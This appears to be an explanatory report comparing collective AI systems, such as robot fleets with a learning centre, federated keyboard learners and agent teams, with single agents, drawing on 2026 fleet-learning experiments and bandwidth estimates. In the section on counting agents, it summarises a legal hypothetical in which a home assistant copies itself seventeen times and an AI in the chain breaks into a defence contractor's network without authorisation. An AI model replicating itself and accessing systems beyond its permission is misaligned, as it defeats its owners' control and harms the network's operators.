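# Collective AI systems that pool experience and share updates, compared with single agents

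## What collective and single-agent designs are

A collective AI system consists of many agents that share what they learn, the decisions they make, or both. The agents are often robots or vehicles, but they can also be programs on phones or servers. A single-agent system has one stream of experience and one decision-maker. Even a model that runs on thousands of chips is a single agent if everything it observes feeds one process that chooses its actions.

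Suppose forty robot arms in a warehouse pack phones into boxes, and one arm fumbles a lid. Its computer uploads the camera images, joint positions, and movements from that attempt, labeled as a failure. Computers elsewhere collect such records from all forty arms, train an improved program on them, and send it to every arm, so even arms that never fumbled a lid now handle lids differently.

Each arm is an agent, a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in current robots this is usually a neural network. Training changes the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. Engineers can copy weights exactly from one machine to another, which they can't do with a human packer's skill, and this is a good part of the case for collective designs. The centre is the group of computers that gathers records, trains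 on them and sends back the results. Those results are called a shared update, which is usually new weights but can also be a map or a plan. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), fleets of up to 96 robots ran this loop on real tasks, including phone packaging.

### Sharing learning and sharing decisions

The loop does not determine who decides what each arm does while it works. An arm could download the shared policy and then act only on what its own cameras pick up. A central scheduler could tell each arm which order to pack. At the extreme, the centre could command every joint. A system can share learning without sharing decisions, or the reverse, though phrases like "shared brain" conflate the two.

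Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error from rewards, has a formal version of this distinction. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) sorts methods by how much the agents pool while they train and how much they pool while they act. If they pool everything at both stages, a single policy π(a₁, …, aₙ | h₁, …, hₙ) picks the actions of all n agents together, where hᵢ is agent i's history of observations and actions. If they pool only during training, each agent learns its own policy, πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), which uses only that agent's history. Each agent can also learn and act alone throughout.

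According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pooling only during training is the dominant arrangement for cooperative tasks. The trainer may use the full state of the world and every agent's action, but the agents work without it once deployed. A robot fleet with a learning centre is similar, but its training continues during deployment, whereas Amato describes a separate training phase beforehand. Fleet robots also usually work on separate copies of one task, while Amato's agents earn a joint reward for a joint task.

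Two yes-or-no questions would give four combinations. Five designs are worth telling apart, because agents have two quite different ways to share learning.

This report's example of a single agent is Google's Gemini model, which finished the video game Pokémon Blue in 2025. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives Gemini as one example of an AI system that carries out long tasks unaided.

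Software normally runs as identical copies that never learn from each other. One example is the controller that keeps the robot maker Humanoid's robots balanced. It was trained on roughly 15,000 hours of experience, all in simulation, according to Humanoid's *Introducing KinetIQ*. If one robot stumbles on a real floor, the others learn nothing from it unless an engineer changes the simulation.

Fleets with a learning centre already exist in several forms. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes two of them. OpenBot-Fleet pooled only perception, combining images from 72 wheeled robots in different homes to train one shared model for recognising floor. Learning While Deploying pooled the policy itself, using experience and human feedback from 16 two-armed robots to keep improving it after general training.

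Federated learners also improve one model together, but without sharing their records. *Federated Learning* (McMahan and Ramage, 2017) describes the version that Google began testing that year in Gboard, its phone keyboard. A phone downloads the current model, trains it on its user's activity, such as which suggestions the user tapped, and sends back only the resulting change. A server averages the changes from many phones into a new shared model. Phones take part only while they are charging, idle and on Wi-Fi. Participation is on by default, but users can turn it off, as Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better* explains.

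A team consists of separately running agents that work on one task and exchange messages. Arbel and colleagues mention Kimi K2.5, a language model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. Amato's scheme has no obvious place for such a team, whose members can decide together without learning from one another.

| Design | Example | Do agents learn from each other's experience? | Do they share decisions as they act? |
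|---|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | Gemini playing Pokémon Blue | There are no others | There are no others |
| Identical copies | Humanoid's balance controller | No | No |
| Fleet with a learning centre | Learning While Deploying; KinetIQ | Yes, through records sent to the centre | Not necessarily; KinetIQ assigns tasks centrally |
| Federated learners | Gboard as announced in 2017 | Yes, through model changes | No |
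| Team of agents | Kimi K2.5 with sub-agents | Not necessarily | Yes, through messages |

### KinetIQ, a centrally managed fleet

Humanoid, a London company, uses KinetIQ software to run mixed fleets of wheeled and two-legged robots. KinetIQ launched in February 2026, according to The Robot Report's *KinetIQ framework from Humanoid orchestrates robot fleets* (2026). Its design is more divided than the single mind described in press coverage, such as The News International's *Humanoid robots learn to work together using the same AI ‘brain’*.

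Humanoid's *KinetIQ*, a technical overview, describes a system with four layers. The top layer is a fleet agent that receives jobs from warehouse or factory software and assigns them to robots, on a scale of seconds to minutes. It works with orders, locations and the availability of machines, and does not control how a robot grasps objects. If a robot fails, the fleet agent can give the job to another. In the second layer, each robot has a planner that breaks its assignment into steps such as navigating to a shelf, picking up a bottle and checking the result. The third layer carries out each step with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It sets target positions for the hands, torso or pelvis about ten times a second. The lowest layer runs fifty times a second, turns those targets into joint movements and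 keeps the robot upright.

So the centre assigns the tasks, and each robot controls how it carries them out. The movement model estimates how many steps remain in the task. If that number stops falling, the planner can retry, change its approach or pass the problem up to the fleet layer, where a human can step in by writing an instruction or steering the robot directly.

KinetIQ also shares learning, though more of this is still planned. Humanoid states that data from one type of body improves performance across the fleet, and that robots can save a plan and share it with others. Data does not transfer easily between different bodies. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* notes that agents must be alike to share a policy, while unlike agents can share experience only if they can interpret it. To get around this, Humanoid has the movement model output target positions and leaves the joints to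 the layer below. Wheeled and two-legged robots use the same upper-body controller, so a manipulation policy need not depend on whether the robot has wheels or legs. The company presents continuous improvement from the deployed fleet, with each operator intervention counted as a penalty in training, as a long-term bet. The central assignment of tasks is further along, and Humanoid has shown it in a video with both body types.

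### One agent or many

Forty warehouse robot arms that run one network can be accurately described as one agent with forty bodies or as forty agents with one mind. In Amato's formalism, if communication is fast, free and perfect, an engineer can treat the team as one agent by combining all the agents' observations into one observation and all their actions into one action, then train it with an ordinary single-agent method. *Networked AI* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines a higher-level agent as a set of lower-level agents. If the forty arms stand in four work cells, the warehouse contains forty agents, four or one, depending on the level at which they are counted.

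Counting machines doesn't settle it either. Software can move between computers, and people can clone it or split it into diverging versions. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) also points out that one piece of hardware can run several separate models.

Whether a group of AI copies counts as one agent or several can matter in law. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, after which some AI in the chain connects to a defence contractor's network without authorisation. They ask how many AI actors a court would be dealing with. They argue for counting by goals, using the example of identical twins, one of whom always takes the blame for the other. If the guilty twin doesn't care what happens to her sister, punishing the sister deters nobody, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If both are content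 so long as either one gets her way, punishing one of them achieves nothing, and the law has to treat them as a single agent. The reasoning seems sound for deterrence, but it is hard to apply because, as Arbel and colleagues concede, two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

To judge whether a system is one agent or several, engineers can check whether its agents have the same goals, run the same weights, and draw on the same memory. They can also check what each agent does when disconnected from the others. These checks often give different answers.

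Agents' weights can be more or less similar. A reader's comment on *AGIs as collectives*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, lists four levels of similarity, from most to least alike: bit-for-bit identical systems, one network with different memories, networks descended from a common ancestor, and wholly different architectures. Copies of Humanoid's balance controller on the same type of robot use the same network. Gboard phones start each round with the same network, but their copies diverge as they train on their own users' data. A learning fleet can also be mixed, because some robots may still be running an older version of the policy. Agents in a team can have any of these levels of similarity.

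Grouping the designs by shared memory gives a different division. Copies of a controller share no memory. A learning fleet pools its records centrally, but a working robot typically can't look them up and benefits from them only through its weights. The saved plans in KinetIQ come closer to a shared memory. Gboard's 2017 design left the records on each phone, and the server did not keep individual updates after averaging them. Members of a team have separate memories and know only as much about each other's work as their messages contain.

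Agents can have different goals even when those goals are worded identically. Arbel and colleagues call a goal "indexical" if it counts as met only when the agent itself meets it. For example, every copy of a balance controller has the goal of staying upright, but each copy meets that goal only if its own robot stays upright. Phones that train a keyboard model together also serve separate users. In contrast, KinetIQ's robots work toward a common goal set at the fleet level, and the members of a team also work toward a common goal.

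Cutting the link gives the clearest results. The same commenter proposes cutting every cable between two groups of computers and counting at least two agents if both groups still steer toward some outcome afterwards. A single agent has no link to another agent, and a cut through the middle of its network would leave two useless halves. Independent copies carry on as before. A phone keyboard keeps working but stops improving. Team members can continue with the parts they have but can't combine their results.

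What a robot in a fleet can do after losing its connection depends on where its policy runs. Humanoid runs its movement model both on the robots and in the cloud, and each prediction covers one or two seconds of motion. A robot that relied on the cloud would therefore run out of movement instructions almost at once. A robot with the model on board could finish its current step but would receive no new jobs from the fleet layer. Disconnection is the most useful of the tests for anyone building or judging a system, because an engineer can run it and observe the result, whereas goals have to be inferred.

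### Where the designs came from

James Kuffner, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who was then working at Google, coined the term "cloud robotics" in 2010, according to the Aspen Institute's *Robots with the Heads in the Clouds*. Kuffner's slides, *Cloud-Enabled Humanoid Robots* (2010), start with small humanoids built at the University of Tokyo in the 1990s, whose motors and sensors were physically separate from their high-level software. Kuffner argued that wireless networks had since become fast enough for data centres to take over heavy computation from many robots. The robots would mostly share information: maps, the names and masses of objects, and instructions for grasping them. But the slides also propose a library of reusable skills and mining the history of all connected robots, which is close to fleet learning. In a 2016 keynote, Kuffner, by then at the Toyota Research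 Institute, predicted that robots and vehicles would learn from one another and become more intelligent collectively, according to The Robot Report's *Cloud Robotics Will Lead to General-Purpose Robots, Says Toyota's Kuffner*.

Federated learning began from nearly the opposite concern to cloud robotics, which moves as much as possible to the centre. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) wanted to train a shared model without centrally storing everything people type and photograph. They named the method after the loose federation of devices that a server coordinates, and its defining feature is that a device never uploads its training data. According to Google's *Synthetic and federated*, all the language models that Gboard trains on user data and runs in production now use federated learning.

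Google has changed what the term "federated learning" covers. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new Gboard system in which phones upload their training data in encrypted form. Only programs that appear in a public log can decrypt the data, and they run inside trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a server that even its operator can't look into. Google calls this federated learning under a 2024 definition based on users' control over their data rather than on where training happens. Under the 2016 definition, it is centralised learning with strong access controls. The older definition is better for comparing designs, because what agents send determines how much data the network must carry and what the central server can inspect.

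## Measuring what pooled experience adds

Pooling is worthwhile only if the shared policy improves when more robots contribute to it. There is reason to expect this, because robots have little experience to learn from. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that language models could learn from an enormous stock of existing text, but nothing similar exists for robot movement. A common way to produce such data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot through a task. Every hour of teleoperation requires a robot and a person, and as far as Potter can tell, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

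Levine, Pastor and colleagues collected over 800,000 grasp attempts in two months from 6 to 14 robot arms at Google (*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, 2016). The arms had slightly different cameras, wear and objects, which made the data more varied. Each day the team trained one network on the latest attempts and put it on the robots the next day, according to Levine's *Deep Learning for Robots* (2016).

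Three experiments from 2026 give a better idea of how much a pooled fleet learns. All three used robots made by AgiBot, which also took part in the experiments.

### Speed, quantity and variety

A larger fleet gathers experience faster than a small one, and it ends up with more in total if both run for the same number of hours. Its experience is also more varied, because it comes from more machines, work tables, operators and objects. One robot can gather as much experience as a fleet if it runs for long enough, and it can get some variety if people keep changing its surroundings, but it can't match the fleet's speed.

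S(N, h) is the success rate of a policy after N robots have each contributed h hours. An equal-time comparison sets S(N, h) against S(1, h). A company that already owns 96 robots needs this comparison to decide whether to pool their experience or let each one learn alone. An equal-experience comparison sets S(N, h) against S(1, N × h), so that one robot gets as many hours as the whole fleet had. A company needs this comparison to decide whether to buy more robots or run one for longer. It also shows whether variety helps when the amount of experience is equal. Most of the 2026 experiments fix the hours per robot, so they are equal-time comparisons.

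### SOP: one, two and four robots

In *SOP* (scalable online post-training), Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026) connected ten two-armed robots to a single learner in the cloud. Post-training means further training of a model that already has general skills. All ten robots started with the same vision-language-action model, which the team had tuned on about 160 hours of robot data.

SOP uses the same loop as the warehouse arms described earlier, but adds human operators. An operator watches each attempt and can take control when the robot is about to fail. The robot then uploads a record of the attempt, including anything the operator did. The learner mixes these records with older demonstrations as it adjusts the weights, and each robot switches to the new weights between attempts. The robots and the learner run independently, so a slow robot doesn't delay the rest of the system.

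Experience gathered this way is on-policy, meaning it comes from running the current policy and so shows that policy's mistakes. Demonstrations lack this property, because a skilled operator rarely gets a robot into the positions where the policy goes wrong.

SOP specifies how records and weights are transferred, but not how the learner uses the records to improve the weights. Pan and colleagues tried two existing methods for that. With HG-DAgger, the policy learns to imitate what operators did when they took over. With RECAP, a second network estimates how well an attempt is going, and the policy learns to favour movements that raised the estimate.

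The team trained a single policy on ten robots, with four restocking grocery shelves, three folding laundry and three assembling boxes. After three hours with HG-DAgger, the policy succeeded in 94%, 96% and 98% of trials on the three tasks. Both training methods worked better inside the loop than outside it. That comparison tests the whole loop, including how quickly corrections reach the robots, so it can't show how much the number of robots mattered.

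Pan and colleagues repeated the grocery task with one, two and four robots, stopping each run at 180 minutes. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their figures.

| Robots | Success after 180 minutes | Minutes to reach 80% success | Speed-up | Robot-minutes to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 173.6 | 1 | 174 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 126.5 | 1.4 | 253 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 71.7 | 2.4 | 287 |

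Four robots reached 80% in 72 minutes, 2.4 times as fast as one robot. With proportional scaling, they would have taken 43 minutes, so they achieved about 60% of the ideal fourfold speed-up. Two robots achieved 69% of the ideal twofold speed-up. Pan and colleagues describe the scaling as "near-linear" and state that adding robots cuts the time to a target roughly in proportion, but that is too generous a description of these results.

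Going from one robot to two gave a 1.4-fold speed-up, and going from two to four gave a further 1.8-fold. A fixed overhead, such as time for the learner to get started, would have made the second doubling less useful than the first, so it doesn't seem to explain the loss. The times are sensitive to chance, though. The lone robot reached 80% only about six minutes before the end of its run and finished half a point above it. With slightly worse luck in testing, it would have missed the target, and there would have been no speed-up to calculate.

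The success rates after 180 minutes are more reliable. The main grocery test used 200 trials, and if the fleet-size test did too, chance could shift each rate by roughly five points either way. That variation is too small to explain the 12-point gap between one robot and four, but it could explain the gap of about four points between two robots and four. Pan and colleagues leave open whether the trend continues in much larger fleets.

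They also compared two kinds of experience, using a model trained on only half of their original data. Another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of on-policy experience, measured in clock time, raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. If the team used four robots, as it did in its other small-scale tests, those three hours amount to 12 robot-hours, each of which still added about 40 times as much to the success rate as an hour of demonstrations.

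This effect is larger than any in the fleet-size test, but it supports learning during deployment rather than pooling, because a lone robot can collect on-policy experience too. On-policy experience also doesn't replace the original training. In the fleet-size test, one robot that started from the full data finished at 80.5%, so starting with half the data lowered the final result about as much as cutting the fleet from four robots to one.

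### Learning While Deploying: 16 robots and eight tasks

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy with 16 robots. Four robots worked on four kinds of grocery restocking. The other twelve worked in groups of three on brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes, which take three to five minutes each.

The learner first trained on 652.5 hours of stored data. About half were demonstrations, and the rest were earlier policies' successes and failures, along with sessions in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. The fleet then ran for four hours and gathered about 60 robot-hours of new experience, which the learner mixed with the stored data. Operators stepped in when a robot needed correcting.

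Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning in both stages. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and a network called a critic estimates how much reward a given action will eventually bring. The robots act in chunks of 30 movements, which take about a second. In the online stage, the learner trains the critic towards this target:

y = r + γᴴ · Quantile_τ(V(s′))

Here r is the reward earned during the chunk, H is the number of movements in it, and s′ is the situation afterwards. The factor γ, set to 0.9999, makes later rewards count slightly less. V(s′) is the distribution of values that the critic assigns to actions robots have taken in that situation, and τ determines which point of the distribution the learner uses.

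A simpler method would reduce V to a single number during training. That is risky with pooled data, because the records come from many robots with very different results. If most attempts fumble a lid and some place it neatly, an average mixes the two outcomes, whereas a high quantile stays close to the value of the neat placements. When the distribution is very spread out, the learner lowers τ to rely less on optimistic values. The policy then shifts towards actions to which the critic assigns high values, while a penalty limits how far it moves from its original behaviour.

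| Training | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84% | 68% | 76% |
| HG-DAgger | 96% | 73% | 85% |
| RECAP | 95% | 77% | 85% |
| Learning While Deploying, stored data only | 97% | 79% | 88% |
| Learning While Deploying, with new fleet experience | 99% | 91% | 95% |

The 95% average combines two kinds of score. The grocery score is the share of whole attempts that succeeded. For the long tasks, evaluators scored each step, giving half a point if it needed a retry or had a small flaw. A robot can score high on steps and still leave many drinks unfinished. For example, a robot that fails one step in ten at random completes a six-step task without a failure only about half the time.

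The comparison with HG-DAgger and RECAP is evidence for the learning method rather than for pooling, because both of those methods also learned from data pooled across the robots. Adding the fleet's new experience to the stored data raised the overall score by 7 points and the score on long tasks by 12. But Wang and colleagues did not vary the number of robots, so their results do not show whether four robots would have done nearly as well as 16.

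One test relevant to pooling replaced the distribution with a single-number estimate and left the rest of the training unchanged. New fleet experience then raised the score on long tasks by 6 points, from 72% to 78%, compared with 12 points for the full method. When a fleet gains little from pooling, the cause may therefore be a poor learning method rather than too few robots.

### Collective experience learning: up to 96 robots

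In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, researchers at Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI trained a separate policy for each of five tasks: arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a phone charger, assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box. They call the approach collective experience learning. A policy running in the cloud controlled the phone-packing fleet, which grew to 96 robots.

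The researchers first prepared each policy with demonstrations and human corrections. After that, the robots learned only from their own attempts, which operators labelled as successes or failures. A packing attempt lasts two to three minutes, and a failure label doesn't identify the moment when things went wrong or what the robot should have done. The learner gets around this by using each failure to search for relevant successes:

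1. It cuts a clip of up to three seconds from the failed attempt, ending a third of a second before the recording does, because the last frames may come after the mistake.
2. It turns each frame into a list of numbers that describes the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints.
3. It compares the clip with every successful attempt in the shared store and finds the stretch of each one that matches best.
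4. It keeps the closest matches, typically ten, and extends each by a second in both directions.
5. It trains on those stretches more often than on others, so that the policy imitates what worked in a similar situation.

In the third step, the matching stretch may be up to about twice as long as the clip, so the search can also find successes in which the robot moved more slowly. For a clip of M frames, the learner pairs each frame i with a frame p(i) of the successful attempt, moving forward through that attempt one or two frames at a time. It looks for the pairing with the lowest average distance, (1/M) Σ ‖zᵢ − z′ₚ₍ᵢ₎‖, where zᵢ and z′ₚ₍ᵢ₎ are the lists of numbers for the two frames.

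The search can thus use one robot's failure to find successful attempts by other robots. For example, if an arm lets the lid of the phone box topple over, the search can find attempts in which other arms set it down properly. The policy never imitates the failed movements.

The policy improved only when the learner used this search to select from the pooled experience. With 16 robots packing phones, the policy started at 79.2% and reached 86.7% with the search. When the researchers switched the search off and had the learner sample all pooled successes equally, the policy fell to 64.2%.

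The researchers tested every policy in 120 trials, split between two robots that had contributed no training data. Both robots were the same model as those in the fleet, so the trials show whether a policy transfers to a new machine of the same type, but not to a different type. *SOP* and *Learning while Deploying* report no tests on robots kept out of training.

| Task | Starting policy | 2 robots | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots | 32 robots | 64 robots | 96 robots |
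|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 98.3% | – | 96.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% | – | – | – |
| T-shirt | 85.8% | – | 83.3% | 94.2% | 98.3% | – | – | – |
| Charger | 60.0% | 40.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% | – | – | – |
| Stool | 81.7% | – | – | 75.0% | 92.5% | 93.3% | – | – |
| Phone packing | 79.2% | – | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

Phone packing shows the effect of fleet size most clearly. Going from 16 robots to 96 raised the success rate from 86.7% to 98.3%, as failures fell from 16 in 120 trials to 2 in 120. That difference is too large to be chance, although the gain from 64 robots to 96 could be. The success rate rose more slowly in larger fleets. Going from 16 robots to 32 added 5.8 percentage points, and the next 64 robots added another 5.8. The failure rate fell more steadily, by between a third and slightly over a half with each doubling from 4 robots to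 64.

The number of robots worth pooling therefore depends on the task and on how reliable the policy needs to be. Eight robots were enough for flowers, while phone packing was still improving at 32. An owner who would accept nine good boxes out of ten could stop at 32, but one who has to unpack and redo every bad box may well want the other 64.

The researchers also compared their fleets with one robot using RLT, a method that leaves the large model unchanged and learns small adjustments to its movements. Averaged over the five tasks, the largest fleets beat it by 12.3 points. On phone packing, the single robot reached 85.0% after about 40 attempts, with a human in control about 40% of the time, while the 96-robot fleet reached 98.3% with 9,834 attempts. The single robot did better than the eight-robot fleet and nearly as well as the 16-robot one. The comparison doesn't isolate the value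 of pooling, because the method, human help and amount of data all differ. It does show that one robot with good human corrections can be a better choice than a small fleet without them.

### Why small fleets made policies worse

In all five tasks, the smallest fleet ended with a worse policy than it started with. The drops for flowers and T-shirts are small enough to be chance, but the others are harder to attribute to chance. With eight robots, the stool policy fell from 81.7% to 75.0% and the packing policy from 79.2% to 70.8%. With two robots, the charger policy fell from 60.0% to 40.0%.

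Learning from human corrections, the method used to prepare those starting policies, did even worse with a single robot. One robot's corrections lowered the charger policy from 15.8% to 0.8% and the stool policy from 63.3% to 1.7%, and left packing at 1.7%. With 16 robots, packing rose to 67.5%. But one robot was enough to improve the flower policy from 35.8% to 85.8% and the T-shirt policy from 65.0% to 76.7%.

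*Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that the policy may have overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. For small fleets learning without corrections, it suggests that the shared store held too few kinds of success to match the failures. Under either explanation, variety would be the main benefit of pooling.

They are plausible, but two features of the experiment could have produced much the same results. One is that the researchers tested the policies on other robots. A robot that learns alone only has to work at its own table, and its policy may do well there even if it fails on two unfamiliar robots. For a company choosing between pooling and separate learning, the fair test of a separately trained policy is on the robot that trained it, so the 0.8% figure could greatly understate how well separately trained policies would perform.

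The other possible explanation is that the learner didn't keep training on older data. In the correction stage it trained only on human takeovers, and the later store contained only new successes. A policy trained on a narrow stream of new examples can lose earlier skills. Pan and colleagues used the same correction method with a single robot but kept older demonstrations in the mix, and their policy finished at 80.5%. Their task was different, so this isn't proof. Still, if a small fleet is getting worse, mixing old data back in is worth trying before buying more robots.

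Adding robots can also lower the success rate. When the researchers doubled the stool fleet from 8 robots to 16 in the correction stage, success fell from 80.0% to 63.3%, the same rate as before any corrections. They suggest that people could not watch and correct that many robots well.

### An experiment that would separate the benefits

In the packing runs, each robot worked for the same length of time, so 96 robots gathered about six times as much experience as 16. The researchers also added one training process for every four robots, so computing resources grew too, and each process kept its own store of recent successes. The rise from 86.7% to 98.3% could come from more experience, more varied experience, a larger memory or a mix of these.

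No run gave a single robot as much total experience as a large fleet, because one robot would need to run about seven hours a day for 96 consecutive days to match what the fleet did in one day.

The figures from *SOP* allow a rough comparison at equal experience, and it doesn't favour the fleet. The lone robot had reached 80% after 174 robot-minutes. The four robots accumulated the same experience in 43 minutes, but needed another 28 minutes to reach 80%. Variety gave them no visible advantage at the 43-minute point. However, their learner had also had only a quarter as long to train, which makes the comparison unfair to the fleet.

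A proper experiment is feasible with machines that already exist. It needs three runs, all starting from the same policy:

| Run | Robots | Sessions per robot | Total robot-sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and short | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Small and long | 16 | 6 | 96 |
| Large and short | 96 | 1 | 96 |

The two small runs differ in quantity of experience, so the gap between them shows what more experience adds when the robots stay the same. The small long run and the large short run have equal quantity, so the gap between their final success rates shows what variety adds. The benefit of speed is the difference in days that these two runs take to reach a chosen success rate. If their final success rates are equal, the larger fleet only saves time, and fewer robots could learn an equally good policy by running longer.

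The runs would need the same training computation, memory and number of policy updates. Otherwise the long run would have an unfair advantage, because its robots would spend more time correcting recent versions of the policy. The researchers should repeat each run several times and test every policy both on robots that trained it and on robots that didn't. If a small fleet's policy does well on its own robots and badly on others, overfitting is the likely cause.

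Differences between robots and differences between work tables both contribute to variety, among other sources. A fourth run could separate their effects by moving the same 16 robots around all 96 tables. If that eliminates the gap, the differences between tables mattered more than the differences between robots.

The researchers could also make a comparison that needs no new robot time for training. They could train one policy on a sixth of each robot's records from the 96-robot run and another on all the records of just 16 robots, so that both learn from about the same number of attempts. This would leave out the benefit of robots collecting their own policy's latest mistakes, but it would give a quick first estimate of how much variety helps.

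### The human labour that remains

All three systems still depend on people. SOP needs operators to correct the robots or engineers to define rewards for each task. Its throughput roughly doubles with the loop, but the figures exclude the time people spend resetting the scene between attempts. Learning While Deploying also used operators to correct the robots when necessary.

Collective experience learning used human corrections in its preparation but not in its main stage. In the 978 packing attempts kept from the correction stage, humans controlled the robots for 58% of the recorded frames. In the main stage, operators still labelled each attempt, watched for danger and put the objects back. They did this 9,834 times in about seven hours during the 96-robot run, or 24 times a minute. On average, only 65 of the robots were moving at any one time, and resets were among the main reasons for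 the pauses. The whole fleet also stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch.

When robots pool experience, a correction made on one robot can improve the policy on all of them, so the number of corrections need not rise with the size of the fleet. But every attempt needs a label and a reset. Unless robots learn to do both themselves, 96 robots will need about six times as much human labeling and resetting as 16 do.

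## Choosing what agents send and how the centre combines it

The robots in the 2026 experiments uploaded full records of their attempts. A robot can also train on its own records and send only the change in its weights, as a Gboard phone does. It can send its policy's outputs for other policies to imitate, or send a written note or a short program. These options differ in how much information they preserve, how much traffic they cause and how much they disclose about people near the robot.

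| What an agent sends | What the centre loses | Rough size | What it discloses about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw experience | Only detail removed by shrinking or compressing images | 1.6 GB per phone-packing attempt | Everyone and everything in view of the cameras |
| Model changes | The individual attempts | 0.2 to 7 GB per exchange | Nothing directly, but an attacker can sometimes reconstruct examples |
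| Outputs to imitate | Everything outside the situations chosen | Under 1 MB per attempt, if the receiver already has the images | Habits that the policy picked up from people |
| Notes or skills | Whatever words or code can't express | Usually kilobytes | Whatever the agent writes down |

### What each kind of message is good for

Raw records are the most flexible. Engineers can relabel an attempt, train a different model on it or search it for a purpose nobody had in mind when the robot recorded it. The failure search in *Learning from Fleet Experience* depends on full records. But the centre then also holds pictures of people who walked past the robots.

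A change in weights combines the effects of many attempts into one list of numbers. The centre never receives the attempts themselves, so it can't relabel them or work out which one caused a bad change. Ordinary averaging also requires every participant to use the same network, and each robot needs a computer powerful enough to train it.

Distillation trains one policy to produce the same movements as another in a set of situations, so the two policies do not need identical networks. *SOP* describes a method called RLDG that trains a separate specialist for each task by reinforcement learning, records the specialists' best attempts and trains a general policy to imitate them. The general policy learns only from the situations in those recordings, and it can inherit the specialists' mistakes.

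Movement data alone takes up very little space. The cloud sent each phone-packing robot about 1.88 kB of it per second, or a few hundred kilobytes for an attempt of two or three minutes. But a policy can't learn from movements without the matching images, so sending only movements works only if both sides already have the same images, for example from a shared simulator.

Notes and skills suit agents built on language models. In *OpenKAGE* (2026), several agents explore an open world and write down what they learn. A merging agent periodically combines their notes into one shared graph. The agents share executable skills unchanged, since rewriting a program could break it. The merging agent can't copy from the other agents' private memories because its tools can't open them. Keeping locations and dates out of the notes is a weaker protection, because it depends on the model that writes the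 notes following an instruction.

The centre can also be selective about what it sends back to the agents. *Edge-Native Embodied Intelligence for Action-Aware Wireless Edge Networks* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a nearby server diagnose a robot's recurring failures, generate training data for them and return a compact "skill patch" instead of a whole model.

### The bandwidth of records and weights

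The 96-robot fleet completed about 24 attempts a minute, and a typical phone-packing record takes up 1.58 GB, which comes to 38 GB a minute, or about 5 Gbit/s. The fleet's link to the cloud carries 30 Gbit/s, so the records used about a sixth of it. At the same rate per robot, about 570 robots would have filled the link. Over the whole run, the 9,834 attempts add up to about 15.5 TB.

Nearly all of this is uncompressed images. An attempt has around 3,500 time steps, each with 0.45 MB of images from three cameras, already shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. Video compression could probably cut the total at least tenfold, though it would lose some detail.

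If each robot had instead exchanged a full set of weights with the centre every hour, the 96 robots would have sent 634 GB an hour, or 1.4 Gbit/s, and received the same amount. The fleet's model, π0, has 3.3 billion weights according to *π0* (2024), the paper that introduced it, so one copy is 6.6 GB at two bytes per weight. The real fleet did not need to exchange weights because its policy ran in the cloud.

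Sending weights hourly would therefore use a little over a quarter of the upload bandwidth that the records used. The advantage would disappear if the weights were sent more often than about every 17 minutes, the time in which a robot produced 6.6 GB of records, or if video compression shrank the records tenfold.

For a fixed set of data, sending weights can require uploading far more than sending the data itself. In *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models*, Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026) split 1,693 simulated demonstrations among eight participants, giving each about 34,000 time steps. If each step took 0.45 MB, as in the phone-packing records, each participant would hold about 15 GB. One full set of weights for π0.5, a newer relative of π0, was 7.24 GB, so each participant would upload 724 GB over 100 rounds of training.

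Engineers can shrink each update with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 2,048-by-2,048 grid of weights, which holds 4.2 million numbers, a robot can train two thin grids, 2,048 by 64 and 64 by 2,048, whose product is added to the original. Together they hold 262,000 numbers, a sixteenth as many. For π0.5, LoRA cut each upload from 7.24 GB to 0.24 GB. One hundred rounds would still require uploading 24 GB, more than uploading the data once. The main reason for federated training of robots is therefore to keep records private, and saving bandwidth is a good reason only when robots gather a lot of data between exchanges.

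A fleet that pools raw records still has to send weights back to any robot that runs its own policy. SOP froze the language part of the model and trained only the parts that handle vision and movement, which cut each download to about 780 MB.

### Federated averaging step by step

The standard way to combine model changes is federated averaging, often shortened to FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2016. One round works as follows:

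1. The centre sends the current weights, θ, to the participants.
2. Participant k trains on its own data for a number of steps and ends with weights θₖ.
3. It sends back the change, θₖ − θ, and the number of examples it used, nₖ.
4. The centre adds the weighted average of the changes to the old weights:

θ_new = θ + Σₖ (nₖ / n)(θₖ − θ)

Here n is the total number of examples. If one robot trained on 300 examples and another on 100, the first robot's change gets three quarters of the weight in the average. The next round starts from θ_new.

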